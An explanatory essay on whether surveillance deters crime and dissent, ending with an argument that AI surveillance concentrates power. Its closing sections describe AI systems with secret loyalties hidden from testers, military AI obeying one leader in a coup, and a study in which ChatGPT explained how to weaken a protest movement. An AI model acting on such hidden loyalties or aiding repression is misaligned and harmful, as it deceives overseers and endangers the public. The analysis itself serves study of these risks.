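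The second half of Schmidt's answer is a fair warning. *Google Douses Privacy Fire* (Claburn, 2009) reported Google's response that critics had taken him out of context because he was talking about the Patriot Act. The company also pointed to a dashboard where users could review and control their account data. But the first half of the answer goes further than the law requires. Schmidt could have warned people about the records without suggesting that they were at fault for what they wanted to hide. The civil liberties group EFF replied that privacy preserves freedom and human rights as well as protecting people from shallow embarrassments. Google's business also depended on people continuing to type private questions into its search engine.

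Schmidt took a different position after Snowden's revelations, but he was criticizing the government's data collection, not his own company's. In an interview quoted in Privacy SOS's *How times have changed*, he said, "You have to take a strong position in favor of privacy," and objected that the National Security Agency had allegedly collected the phone records of 320 million people to identify about 300 who might be a risk.

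### Praising compliance itself

In these executives' statements, only Ellison clearly praises compliance. His sentence about citizens refers to their "best behavior," which goes beyond obeying the law. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the sentence as evidence that "the chilling effects are the point" of such systems.

Among the other executives, Langley comes closest to praising compliance in general, because he hopes to deter people from crime before anyone has to arrest them. But this would amount to such praise only if he also welcomed the effect on people doing nothing illegal.

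Schmidt's remark is broader in one respect, since it covers anything a person might want to keep secret, including an illness or a lawful affair. He seemed to think people should avoid at least some such conduct, but he did not say that Google's records would deter them or that deterrence was a reason to keep the records.

Six executives are not a representative sample of the industry. Most of their remarks became well known because journalists or critics found them alarming, so this collection probably contains more praise for compliance than executives' everyday talk does. They may also speak more freely in private. Siminoff's email, the only statement here written just for colleagues, was bolder than Ring's public position, but he still described the goal as reducing crime.

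## Do people behave better when they are watched?

Ellison predicted that constant recording would put people on their best behavior, and Langley hopes that cameras will make them give up crime. The general idea has some support. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, cites earlier research in which people who believed someone was watching worked harder, gave more to charity, recycled more carefully, voted more and stole less. Most of these are small acts, however, and the effect may not extend to serious crimes such as robbery.

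### Cameras and crime

Most research on cameras and crime concerns closed-circuit television (CCTV), in which cameras send video to a control room or a recorder. In 2019 the criminologists Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas combined the results of 76 CCTV studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, they included only studies that measured crime before and after the cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop of a tenth in both areas would not be evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

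Piza and colleagues found 13 percent less crime in places with cameras, as College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police, reports. Where the comparison would lead one to expect 100 crimes, there were 87. The average hides large differences between crimes and places:

| Crime or place | Studies | Difference with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offenses | 6 | 20% fewer |
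| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% fewer |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% fewer |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant difference |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant difference |
| Parking lots | 8 | 37% less crime |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less crime |
| Town and city centers | 33 | No significant difference |

"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain whatever difference the researchers saw, so it doesn't prove that cameras never prevent violence. Cameras can also increase recorded crime, because operators notice offenses that nobody would have reported. If operators notice many street fights, the police figures could hide a decline in fighting.

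One plausible reason for the pattern is that a thief can look for a camera and choose another car, while someone who throws a punch outside a bar may not be thinking about cameras. But the College of Policing notes that none of the reviews tested how the cameras reduced crime. Crime could have fallen because cameras deterred offenders, because guards arrived sooner, or because residents became more careful.

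Crime fell by 15 percent where someone watched the screens live and could respond, but did not fall significantly where nobody did. Schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as lighting and fences, reduced crime by 34 percent, whereas cameras on their own or with one other measure had no significant effect. Some of the reduction may therefore be due to the other measures, such as lighting.

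The result for live monitoring supports the case for AI, because software, unlike human operators, can watch every screen. But the studies that Piza and colleagues combined ended in 2017, before most of today's systems existed, and an alert is of little use if no officer is free to respond.

Of the 50 studies that checked whether cameras push crime into nearby areas, only six found that they did, and 15 found that the nearby areas had become safer too.

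A weakness of this research is that cities often put cameras where crime is unusually bad and may be about to fall anyway. A 2017 review by Alexandrie, also listed by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, used only seven studies, which were either randomized trials or natural experiments, where an accident of timing or policy determines effectively at random which places get cameras. Alexandrie found crime reductions of 24 to 28 percent on public streets and in urban subway stations, but none in parking facilities, where Piza and colleagues had found the largest effect. Both reviews found that cameras can reduce property crime, but it is unclear where they do so best.

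### Plate readers and car theft

Unlike CCTV, license plate readers let police find a particular car miles from the crime. The strongest early studies were two randomized experiments with readers mounted on patrol cars, and neither found a reduction in car theft. In City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, the criminologists and former police officers Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams describe their 2026 working paper on fixed readers like Flock's.

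Mourtgos and Adams compared 216 police agencies that had switched on their first camera with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the following year, vehicle theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the drop in thefts came from the cameras and not from some general improvement. The share of stolen cars recovered did not detectably rise, but the typical recovered car was found about six hours sooner.

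Police also solved about 16 percent more vehicle thefts, but this rise began in the months before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* argues that this timing undermines the idea that the cameras caused the rise. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the fall in thefts, because a broader push might have deterred some thieves even without cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company supplied the installation data but did not pay for the research or influence its results.

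Even if the cameras caused all the extra arrests, a thief's risk did not change much. Police made an arrest in 8.2 percent of reported vehicle thefts in 2023, and a 16 percent increase would raise that to 9.5 percent. This falls well short of the deterrence Langley hopes for. Mourtgos and Adams did not study violent crime.

### Flock's million crimes

Langley made a much larger claim on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026, saying that Flock had "helped clear just north of a million crimes" the previous year. Police clear a crime when they close the case, usually by arresting someone. When the host, John Collison, asked what "help clear" meant, Langley replied that Flock had been involved in the arrest or clearance, and that in a lot of those cases it did everything except put on the handcuffs. In another interview, quoted by The Drive, he said that over a million cases "were solved" with the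 technology.

The company's written claim is weaker. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) says that Flock "supported" more than a million "criminal investigations and incidents", but an investigation can use a plate reader without solving the crime. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) likewise reports that the company claims to have aided about a million investigations.

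Flock arrived at the figure by surveying its police customers, and nearly 700 responded. Some counted the cases in which Flock had helped, and the rest estimated a percentage. Flock took estimates from 307 agencies, gave more weight to those with more crime, and calculated that its technology had played a part in about 20 percent of the cases its customers cleared. It then applied that rate to all its customers and added unsolved cases in which police had searched the system, help given to neighboring departments, drone flights and missing persons. The company calls the results "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

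Judging by Flock's own numbers, most of the million are probably not solved crimes. If 20 percent of its customers' cleared cases came to a million, those customers must have cleared 5 million cases in a year. Flock estimates that they handle just over 40 percent of the country's crime, so at the same rate all American police would have cleared about 12 million cases. Yet in an earlier study Flock equated 700,000 crimes with 10 percent of all reported crime, which implies a national total of only 7 million, solved and unsolved. The two studies may have counted different kinds of crime, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

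The 20 percent figure also has problems. Flock checked that the agencies in its survey resembled its other customers in population, but agencies that like the product may have been more willing to answer. Flock also asked whether its product was involved, not whether the police would have failed without it. If a witness names the burglar and a detective then looks up the burglar's car, Flock was involved, but the case was already nearly solved.

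Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the academics who oversaw the earlier study, has since told 404 Media that he would have done things "much differently". He said police departments' data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis (*Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*).

Atlanta, where Flock is based, shows how hard it is to judge the cameras from clearance rates. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that the city's police cleared 9.9 percent of vehicle thefts in 2021 and 3.9 percent in 2024, before the rate recovered to 10.2 percent. A wave of thefts of vulnerable Kia cars caused much of the swing, and nobody knows how many cases the police would have cleared without Flock. The figures provide no evidence of a large benefit, though a modest one is possible.

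### Body cameras and police conduct

Ellison was most confident that recording would improve the police. The best test of a similar idea was in Washington, DC, where Yokum and colleagues worked with the police department as it introduced body cameras in 2015 and 2016. Two of the three researchers worked for the city or its police.

Yokum and colleagues randomly gave body cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without them, so the two groups should have differed only by chance. Many earlier studies had compared officers before and after they got cameras, or officers who happened to wear them with officers who didn't, so something other than the camera may explain any difference. The department required officers to start recording when a call came in or when they began any police action on their own initiative. The researchers tracked official records for at least seven months and published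 their analysis plan before they had the results.

The cameras had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers per year than officers without them, but given the margin of error, the true effect could have been anywhere from about 97 fewer uses to 245 more. Civilian complaints were higher by 57 per 1,000 officers, also within the margin of error.

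The trial is also a rare test of Ellison's claim about citizens, if he meant people in front of police cameras. Yokum and colleagues counted arrests for disorderly conduct, arrests for assaulting an officer, and injuries to officers, partly to see whether civilians behaved better on camera. They found no significant change in these either.

Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* reports that the Washington result surprised many people because the best-known earlier experiment, in Rialto, California, in 2012, had suggested that cameras calmed encounters. In other trials, force had risen at some sites and fallen at others. The Washington result fits the research Lukens cited in his reply to Ellison, which found no consistent effect.

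Yokum and colleagues considered several ways in which the trial could have missed a real effect:

- Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, and may have changed their behavior too. But neither group's use of force or complaints changed after the cameras arrived.
- Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had whatever effect cameras can have. But the body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are around.
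- Officers may not have switched their cameras on. But those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

None of these explains the result well. The simplest explanation is that officers and civilians stopped noticing the cameras, or never took much notice of them.

Another possibility is that the recordings rarely had consequences. The trial did not measure discipline, but a rough calculation shows how unlikely punishment could have been. The officers with cameras recorded about 145,000 hours a year, at just over 11 minutes a video, and watching it all would take more than 70 people working full time. If supervisors watched one video in 50 and punished one in ten of the violations they saw, an officer who broke a rule on camera would face a 1-in-500 chance of punishment. AI that reviewed every video and never missed a violation would raise that chance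 to one in ten, but no higher unless supervisors also punished a larger share of violations.

Ellison's system, with its constant recording and instant alerts, might therefore do better than Washington's, but only if commanders acted on what it showed. Plate-reader systems already log police searches. Mourtgos and Adams cite a *Washington Post* report that at least 50 officers had been charged with or accused of misusing such systems, including a police chief in Georgia who looked up his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times. In one Missouri city, officers gave a single word as the reason for 85 percent of their searches. By contrast, another Georgia department fired five officers in 2026 after software flagged suspicious searches. The firings may have shown their colleagues that someone reads the log.

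### Chilling effects on lawful behavior

Lawyers and judges long thought chilling effects were too speculative to measure. Eddington (2026) notes in *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* that the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Army surveillance on this ground in 1972. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote the leading account of chilling effects, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable". Eddington, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes mass surveillance, argues that researchers have now proved them.

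Jon Penney, a legal scholar and research fellow at Citizen Lab, has done much of this work. Schneier writes in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* that Penney's theory names four things that make people censor themselves: surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority. Their effects add up. Suppose a woman attends a lawful march and then gets a text message from the police, addressed to her by name, saying that the event "may" have broken the law. She now knows that the police watched her and can identify her. She doesn't know which law they mean, and they can arrest her.

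Penney also thinks that a chilling effect does more than silence people. Schneier and Penney write in *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus* that chilling effects also "produce conforming and compliant speech". The woman may skip the next march and also post something friendly about the police.

The theory's best-known test is *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), which compared what people read on Wikipedia before and after Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance in June 2013. Penney analyzed more than 81 million page views. He chose 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Reading them is legal, but a reader might worry about how it looks.

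His method, called an interrupted time series, uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it. If the articles had been gaining 1,000 views a month and had reached 100,000 in May, the trend predicts 101,000 for June. An actual figure of about 81,000 would be 20 percent below the prediction.

Penney found a sudden, statistically significant drop in traffic, though summaries of his study differ on how large the drop was. Eddington puts it at 20 percent, while Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts it at nearly 30 percent and adds that traffic fell further for the topics people considered most sensitive.

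The main doubt is about how Penney counted readers. He looked for a break in the trend because a lower average after June 2013 might only reflect a general decline in traffic. *Recent research* (2017), in the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, points out that traffic was declining in his data because he counted only visits from desktop computers while readers were switching to phones. His method can allow for a steady switch, but if the switch sped up in the middle of 2013, some of the apparent chilling effect would just be people reading the same articles on their phones.

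*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, summarizes two other studies of the same period with similar findings. Marthews and Tucker used Google data from 41 countries and found fewer searches for terms that might get people in trouble with the government or embarrass them personally. Rosso and colleagues found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. Surveillance may therefore have led some people to switch search engines rather than stop reading about these subjects.

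Surveys suggest that many people hold back when they are watched, though this evidence relies on people's accounts of their own behavior. Eddington cites a 2013 survey of more than 520 American writers by the free speech group PEN America, in which one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond. In a 2020 survey of Swiss internet users, which Festic and colleagues summarize, 20 to 45 percent reported holding back, depending on the activity.

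### A randomized test of the chill

Festic and colleagues' own study, published in 2026, is a stronger test because they decided at random who would be reminded of surveillance and when. For six weeks in 2023, they sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a short news article every few days, 19 times in all. Each time, a participant had a 70 percent chance of getting a version of the article that discussed data collection and a 30 percent chance of getting one that didn't. One article was about new abortion bans in American states, and its surveillance version was about women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them under the bans. Participants thought the study was about online news.

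Reminders of surveillance made people less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They also made people less comfortable searching for information and revealing personal details. For someone who would otherwise have had a 70 percent chance of feeling comfortable, the chance fell to about 67 percent for searching and 64 percent for revealing details. These effects are small, but across millions of people they can leave many things unsaid.

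Most of the answers were about comfort, and people who feel slightly uncomfortable may still post. The reminders raised participants' sense of being watched online by less than a tenth of a point, although their comfort with sharing opinions fell by more. The surveillance articles may simply have been more alarming than the others, or people's general beliefs about surveillance may be hard to change in a few minutes. The effect also did not clearly build up over the six weeks. Participants who happened to get more reminders were less comfortable searching than those who got fewer, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or revealing details.

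On the other hand, the experiment could have missed much of the chilling effect. Everyone in it already lived with online tracking, so it measured only the effect of one more reminder of being watched. In discussion groups afterward, some participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it.

Not every study finds a chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior. The effect may also depend on what people fear the watcher will do with the information. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression in authoritarian Kazakhstan.

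### Why dissent may be easier to deter than violence

A camera system can fail to stop violence and still discourage dissent, because people who dissent lawfully have more choice about whether to act. Someone who hits a stranger in a rage doesn't weigh the chance of arrest, even if it is high. A person deciding whether to join a march usually has days to think about it and can easily stay home.

A very small risk may be enough to keep someone away from a protest. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that her employer will see her on video and fire her, and that losing her job would cost her $50,000. Her expected loss is $50. One more marcher rarely changes the outcome of a protest, so she may decide that going isn't worth even $50. In Bentham's terms, the probability of punishment (*p*) is tiny, but the loss (*L*) is large and the gain (*G*) is small.

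A burglar knows what he has to stop doing to avoid punishment. A lawful protester can't make herself safe by obeying the law, because she was already obeying it. If she doesn't know what will attract attention, her only safe course is to avoid anything that stands out.

People with strong convictions may protest even when they are watched. In *Chilling Effects*, an essay on fear of the Trump administration, Schneier and Penney (2026) cite the No Kings rallies and a citizen mobilization in Minnesota as examples of resistance. Festic and colleagues found that a few participants became more comfortable speaking after a reminder of surveillance, perhaps because they resented it. Surveillance probably deters people most when they care less about the cause or have more to lose.

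The comparison between violence and dissent still rests on studies of different things. Piza and colleagues looked at crime near street cameras, while Penney and Festic studied people online. To test the comparison directly, researchers would have to count both marchers and assaults in a city before and after it put up cameras, and compare the changes with those in a city that put up none.

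## How could AI surveillance put power in fewer hands?

A camera that keeps people away from a march helps whoever they meant to march against. If software does the watching, that person also needs fewer officers to get the same result. From these two points, legal scholars and AI researchers have built an argument that AI surveillance concentrates power. Laid out in full, it has six steps:

1. Rulers depend on many people to watch, police and obey, and those people can bring them down.
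2. AI lets a ruler watch and police a population with fewer people.
3. The machines that replace those people don't refuse orders or expose abuses.
4. Cheap monitoring makes it harder for everyone else to organize.
5. A record of everyone's minor offenses lets the ruler choose whom to punish.
6. Once power has shifted in this way, nobody can shift it back.

Here, "ruler" means anyone who commands the police, whether a dictator, a president or a county sheriff. Steps 1 to 5 lead to the conclusion that power would move to fewer people. Step 6 is needed only for the stronger claim that power would stay with them.

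### 1. Rulers depend on many people

Modern dictators have faced two main threats, revolt by the public and a coup by insiders. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) cite this finding from the political scientist Milan Svolik and add that dictators have usually responded with repression or by buying support from either the general public or a small elite.

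Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which spreads some power through society. The army that protects a ruler is also a danger, because if it is strong enough to crush a revolt, it can also remove the ruler.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that plotters succeed by convincing each soldier that the others have already accepted the coup. They might seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and when nobody opposes them, the claim seems to be true. A tenth of the army can be enough, even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because nobody can safely ask what the others think.

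People can also refuse to obey after soldiers have seized power by force, and a country runs badly if most of its people won't cooperate. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the military eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

Historical evidence supports this step well, although needing helpers doesn't guarantee that a ruler will show restraint. In 1989, for example, Chinese soldiers obeyed orders to fire on protesters in Beijing. Rulers need other people's consent, but they can often get it with pay, fear or propaganda.

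### 2. Fewer people can do the work

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025), an essay by a law professor at the University of Utah, describes three ways in which AI policing favors authoritarian rule. First, an automated force needs fewer people, so a commander has fewer officers to win over before controlling an area. Tokson writes that, at the extreme, one person could dominate an area without any human allies.

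This applies to towns as well as countries. Tokson notes that powerful American sheriffs have a long history of corruption, and he expects more of it if a sheriff has both automated enforcement and few colleagues who could object.

Surveillance can also reduce the number of people a ruler has to please. Karpa and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments with better surveillance can spend less on the public without raising the risk of revolt. A ruler who doesn't know which of a city's residents might lead a revolt may have to subsidize bread or raise pensions to keep all of them content. If the ruler can identify the 500 people most likely to lead one, he can arrest or bribe them and spend less on everyone else.

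So far, AI has done more to replace the people who watch than the people who make arrests. Tokson describes robots in China that patrol public places, scan faces and follow a wanted person until the police arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. In the United States, New York has tried a 400-pound, cone-shaped robot with 16 microphones, and about a dozen other police departments use the same model. Tokson calls such robots an early-stage technology. A ruler who wanted to detain thousands of people would still need thousands of officers, guards and drivers.

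The few people who remain also become harder to replace. If the thousand-camera city described earlier replaced its 420 viewers with two employees who check alerts, either could halve the checking by walking out. But two loyal employees are much easier to find than 420, so on balance the change favors the ruler.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police. He argues that people's inventiveness and unpredictability will remain the party's weak point, especially when officials' blunders cause economic or personal distress. If he is right, a smaller police force may still fail to control unrest.

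### 3. Machines don't refuse or inform

Tokson's second mechanism is the loss of human hesitation. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers didn't fire. When an opposition party spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it away and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated force, which can't be shamed, would have followed its orders.

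The example shows how much human refusal can matter, but it concerns armed force rather than surveillance. The closer parallel is an employee who leaks information, since Tokson also warns that full automation would remove potential whistleblowers.

An illegal surveillance program is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer employees. As a rough illustration, suppose a program needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, it is about 90 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same threat can silence all of them, so large programs are more likely to stay secret than this calculation suggests. But one person can be enough to expose a program, as Edward Snowden did at the National Security Agency without any colleagues joining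 him.

AI systems that refuse some requests may still help with repression. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) includes a small test of this. Of all the study's categories, ChatGPT had its highest compliance rate, 91.7 percent, on the 12 prompts about combining methods, such as facial recognition with social scoring. In one answer, it explained how an undemocratic government could weaken a protest movement by combining surveillance and predictive policing with tailored messages, including rumors about the movement's leaders.

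Twelve prompts are too few to give a reliable rate, and explaining a method is very different from carrying it out. The study still points to a real difficulty, because each part of such a system may look harmless on its own. Davidson similarly says in the interview that setting up a surveillance state involves many fairly narrow tasks. An AI system asked to match faces across two sets of photographs may have no way to know that one set shows people at a rally.

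Designers still decide how obedient an AI system is. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and configuring them to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Automation can also leave better evidence than human work does. In Georgia, five officers lost their jobs over suspicious license plate searches that software had flagged. But a ruler would have good reason to buy systems without such features and to keep outsiders from seeing the logs.

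### 4. Cheap monitoring makes organizing harder

Tokson's third mechanism is the low cost of surveillance. Cameras, drones and robots can watch a large area continuously, which makes it easier to identify a government's opponents and harder for them to organize. He cites early evidence that fewer people protest after police acquire AI surveillance.

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model helps explain why even a slight increase in fear could have a large effect. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before she will join. Someone with a threshold of zero will protest alone.

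Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

Now suppose new cameras make everyone slightly more cautious and raise every threshold by one. The thresholds then run from 1 to 100, so nobody is willing to go first and nobody follows. The average has risen only from 49.5 to 50.5, and everyone dislikes the government as much as before.

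Police who can identify the right person can stop the original protest without frightening anyone else:

| Change to the original crowd | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Every threshold rises by one | 0 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 0 | 0 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 50 | 50 |

In the last case, the people with thresholds from 0 to 49 join the protest as before. The next person needs to see 51 protesters but sees only 50, so the crowd stops growing.

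Facial recognition may also weaken safety in numbers, the main reason people wait for a crowd before protesting. If police can arrest ten people at a protest, each person faces a 10 percent risk of arrest in a crowd of 100 but only a 0.1 percent risk in a crowd of 10,000. A large crowd would protect each person less if cameras could identify everyone and police could visit them later.

The protest in this example is unusually fragile because it depends on a single person to start. Suppose instead that ten people would protest at any risk, and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90. If those 90 thresholds rise by up to nine, everyone still protests, because the ten committed protesters are enough to bring out the next person. If the thresholds rise by ten, the lowest becomes 11 and only the original ten protest. Surveillance can therefore have no visible effect for years and then a very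 large one, and a committed core can make a movement much harder to stop.

#### Hidden opinions

Nobody in a real city knows everyone else's threshold. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that under repression, preference falsification leaves people unsure how many others would join them. On this account, public information threatens an authoritarian government mainly when it shows people what others know and are likely to do, and criticism by itself is less dangerous.

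Chinese censorship seems to follow the same logic. Karpa and colleagues cite research finding that censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. If surveillance makes people hide their views, it can also keep them from organizing, because each of them may conclude that nobody else is angry.

But rulers can't see hidden opinions either. Karpa and colleagues note that a government with too little independent information depends on regional officials and security services, who can exploit that dependence. A ruler who silences the public to prevent a revolt may therefore be more vulnerable to betrayal by insiders. AI could reduce this problem by inferring discontent from what people buy, read and search for, unless people have learned to disguise those habits too.

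#### When repression backfires

Visible repression can make people more willing to oppose their government. Karpa and colleagues write that well-known online activists imprisoned by Saudi Arabia criticized the government less after their release, but that Google searches for their names rose and their followers became more hostile to the government and more active against it. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, some users installed software to get around the block and then discovered other banned material.

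In the crowd with thresholds from 1 to 100, nobody protests because everyone is waiting for at least one other person to start. If an arrest makes everyone angry enough to lower each threshold by one, the first person protests without waiting and the other 99 join in turn. Small changes in people's willingness to protest can therefore hurt a ruler as well as help him.

Surveillance may help a ruler avoid this backlash because it draws less attention than a beating or a mass arrest. Tokson quotes the view that autocracies with such technology may "end up looking less violent" because they prevent unrest. The ruler loses that benefit if officials use what they learn to make arrests that become widely known.

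#### A model of self-censorship

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) modeled the same contest mathematically in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. In their model, each person has a degree of boldness and a level of dissent, from 0 to 1, that she would like to express. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how severely to punish anything beyond that, and how much surveillance to use. The chance that the authority sees someone's dissent rises with both the level of surveillance, *v*, and the amount of dissent the person expresses, *a*. It equals *v* + (1 − *v*) × *a*.

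Suppose a woman would like to express dissent of 0.8, the authority tolerates 0.2, and her boldness is 2. Speaking freely instead of stopping at the limit is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 to her. The punishment for any violation is 1.4. With no surveillance, she has an 80 percent chance of being noticed, so her expected punishment is 1.12, which is less than 1.2, and she speaks freely. If surveillance rises to 0.5, the chance rises to 90 percent and her expected punishment to 1.26, which is more than 1.2, so she stays within the limit.

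Daymude and colleagues prove that for any population there is a policy that silences it completely. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a punishment so severe that nobody risks speaking out, which means it never has to punish anyone. The proof assumes that people believe the threat and don't coordinate with one another.

A real government is unlikely to start there, so they also simulated an authority that governs 100,000 people and changes its policy in small steps, keeping only changes that reduce the combined burden of dissent and punishing it. In one typical run, the authority first relaxed its rules because punishing nearly everyone was too great a burden. It then tightened them gradually, and people reduced their dissent a little each time to stay within the limit. By the end, the authority had suppressed almost all dissent.

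When people were bold enough and had a moderate desire to dissent, however, the authority almost never adopted a policy of suppression and ended up tolerating nearly everything. Daymude and colleagues conclude that early defiance may deter a government from adopting harsher policies by making punishment too burdensome.

People who defy a ruler in large numbers are safer when punishing them all would take many officials. An automated system that froze thousands of bank accounts at once would need fewer officials, making it harder for the public to resist.

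The model leaves out the chain reaction that Granovetter described, because the people in it don't respond to what others do. In preliminary versions with social networks, a small, bold minority could not set off wider defiance. Both models show how surveillance could suppress a movement, but not how often it will.

### 5. Everyone has broken some rule

A ruler who knows about everyone's offenses can punish opponents without inventing charges. Tokson argues that pervasive surveillance could give American police probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, against almost every resident of an area for minor offenses such as speeding or jaywalking. Under current law, police could then arrest virtually anyone and search them, their car and, to a limited extent, their home. Officials could choose their targets for political reasons.

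Suppose each driver in a city commits one minor traffic offense a week, and patrols catch one offense in every 1,000. Over a year, a driver has about a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If the city has 200 opposition activists who drive, patrols will catch about ten of them, along with about 5 percent of other drivers. If cameras record every offense instead, the police will have 52 violations on file for each activist after a year, and they can charge all 200 while ignoring the same offenses by the mayor's friends.

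The charges would all be true, so an activist couldn't defend herself by proving her innocence. She would have to show that the police had ignored the same conduct by other people, and the police would hold most of the evidence.

Forethought also argues that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use these powers fully, and against chosen opponents. A tax agency that can audit only one return in 100 today might use software to examine every return, and someone would then decide which irregularities to pursue.

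More surveillance can also make enforcement fairer. A speed camera that fines every speeding driver gives officers no chance to favor a friend or single out a minority. The danger arises when the system records everyone's offenses but people still decide which ones lead to charges. Minor offenses are especially easy to enforce selectively because no city wants to prosecute all of them. The risk therefore depends less on how much the cameras record than on who controls the records and whether anyone can check how they use them.

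### From surveillance to AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought's report on the subject concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state might insist that military robots follow the commander in chief, even when an order is illegal.
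- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly serve someone else, as a spy would. The head of an AI company could have its systems build this loyalty into their successors, which might eventually run weapons for the army.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people control far more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI: a command structure that gives one person too much control, secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid construction of a private force. Surveillance of the public is not one of them, and none of them requires a network of street cameras.

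The report first discusses surveillance at an earlier stage, when an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. It says that loyal AI systems in government could make it easier to watch the population, censor it and target opponents, and that this could end in a coup by the leader. It raises the idea again in its discussion of unused legal powers. In one hypothetical scenario, a head of state uses AI to watch the public, sue opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country, and then dissolves the legislature.

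In the interview, Davidson adds that officials with ethical standards may refuse to support "really awful surveillance", whereas AI systems could carry it out with far less resistance. This applies Tokson's point about human refusal to the people who run a government.

Tokson thinks AI surveillance makes coups harder to organize, while Forethought thinks AI makes them easier. Both can be true because surveillance mainly protects whoever already controls it. It could help a president detect a plot by generals, which would be welcome in a democracy, but it could also help the same president stay in office illegally.

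In Forethought's account, armed force is still the larger part of the threat. Davidson says a leader might need the loyalty of only 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Coups depend on what everyone expects, so a small active force could look like the winner.

He also says that a company that built a secret loyalty into its AI would have to hide it from its own employees and from outside testers, who might discover it years later with better methods. The company would also have to extend that loyalty to a military that might use hundreds of different AI systems. A head of state has less to hide, because he can demand obedience openly and claim a legal right to it.

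Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He based it partly on imagining two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, for a combined chance of 16 percent. He said the figure should perhaps be higher because either a company or a president might make the attempt. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk but is not independent evidence of it.

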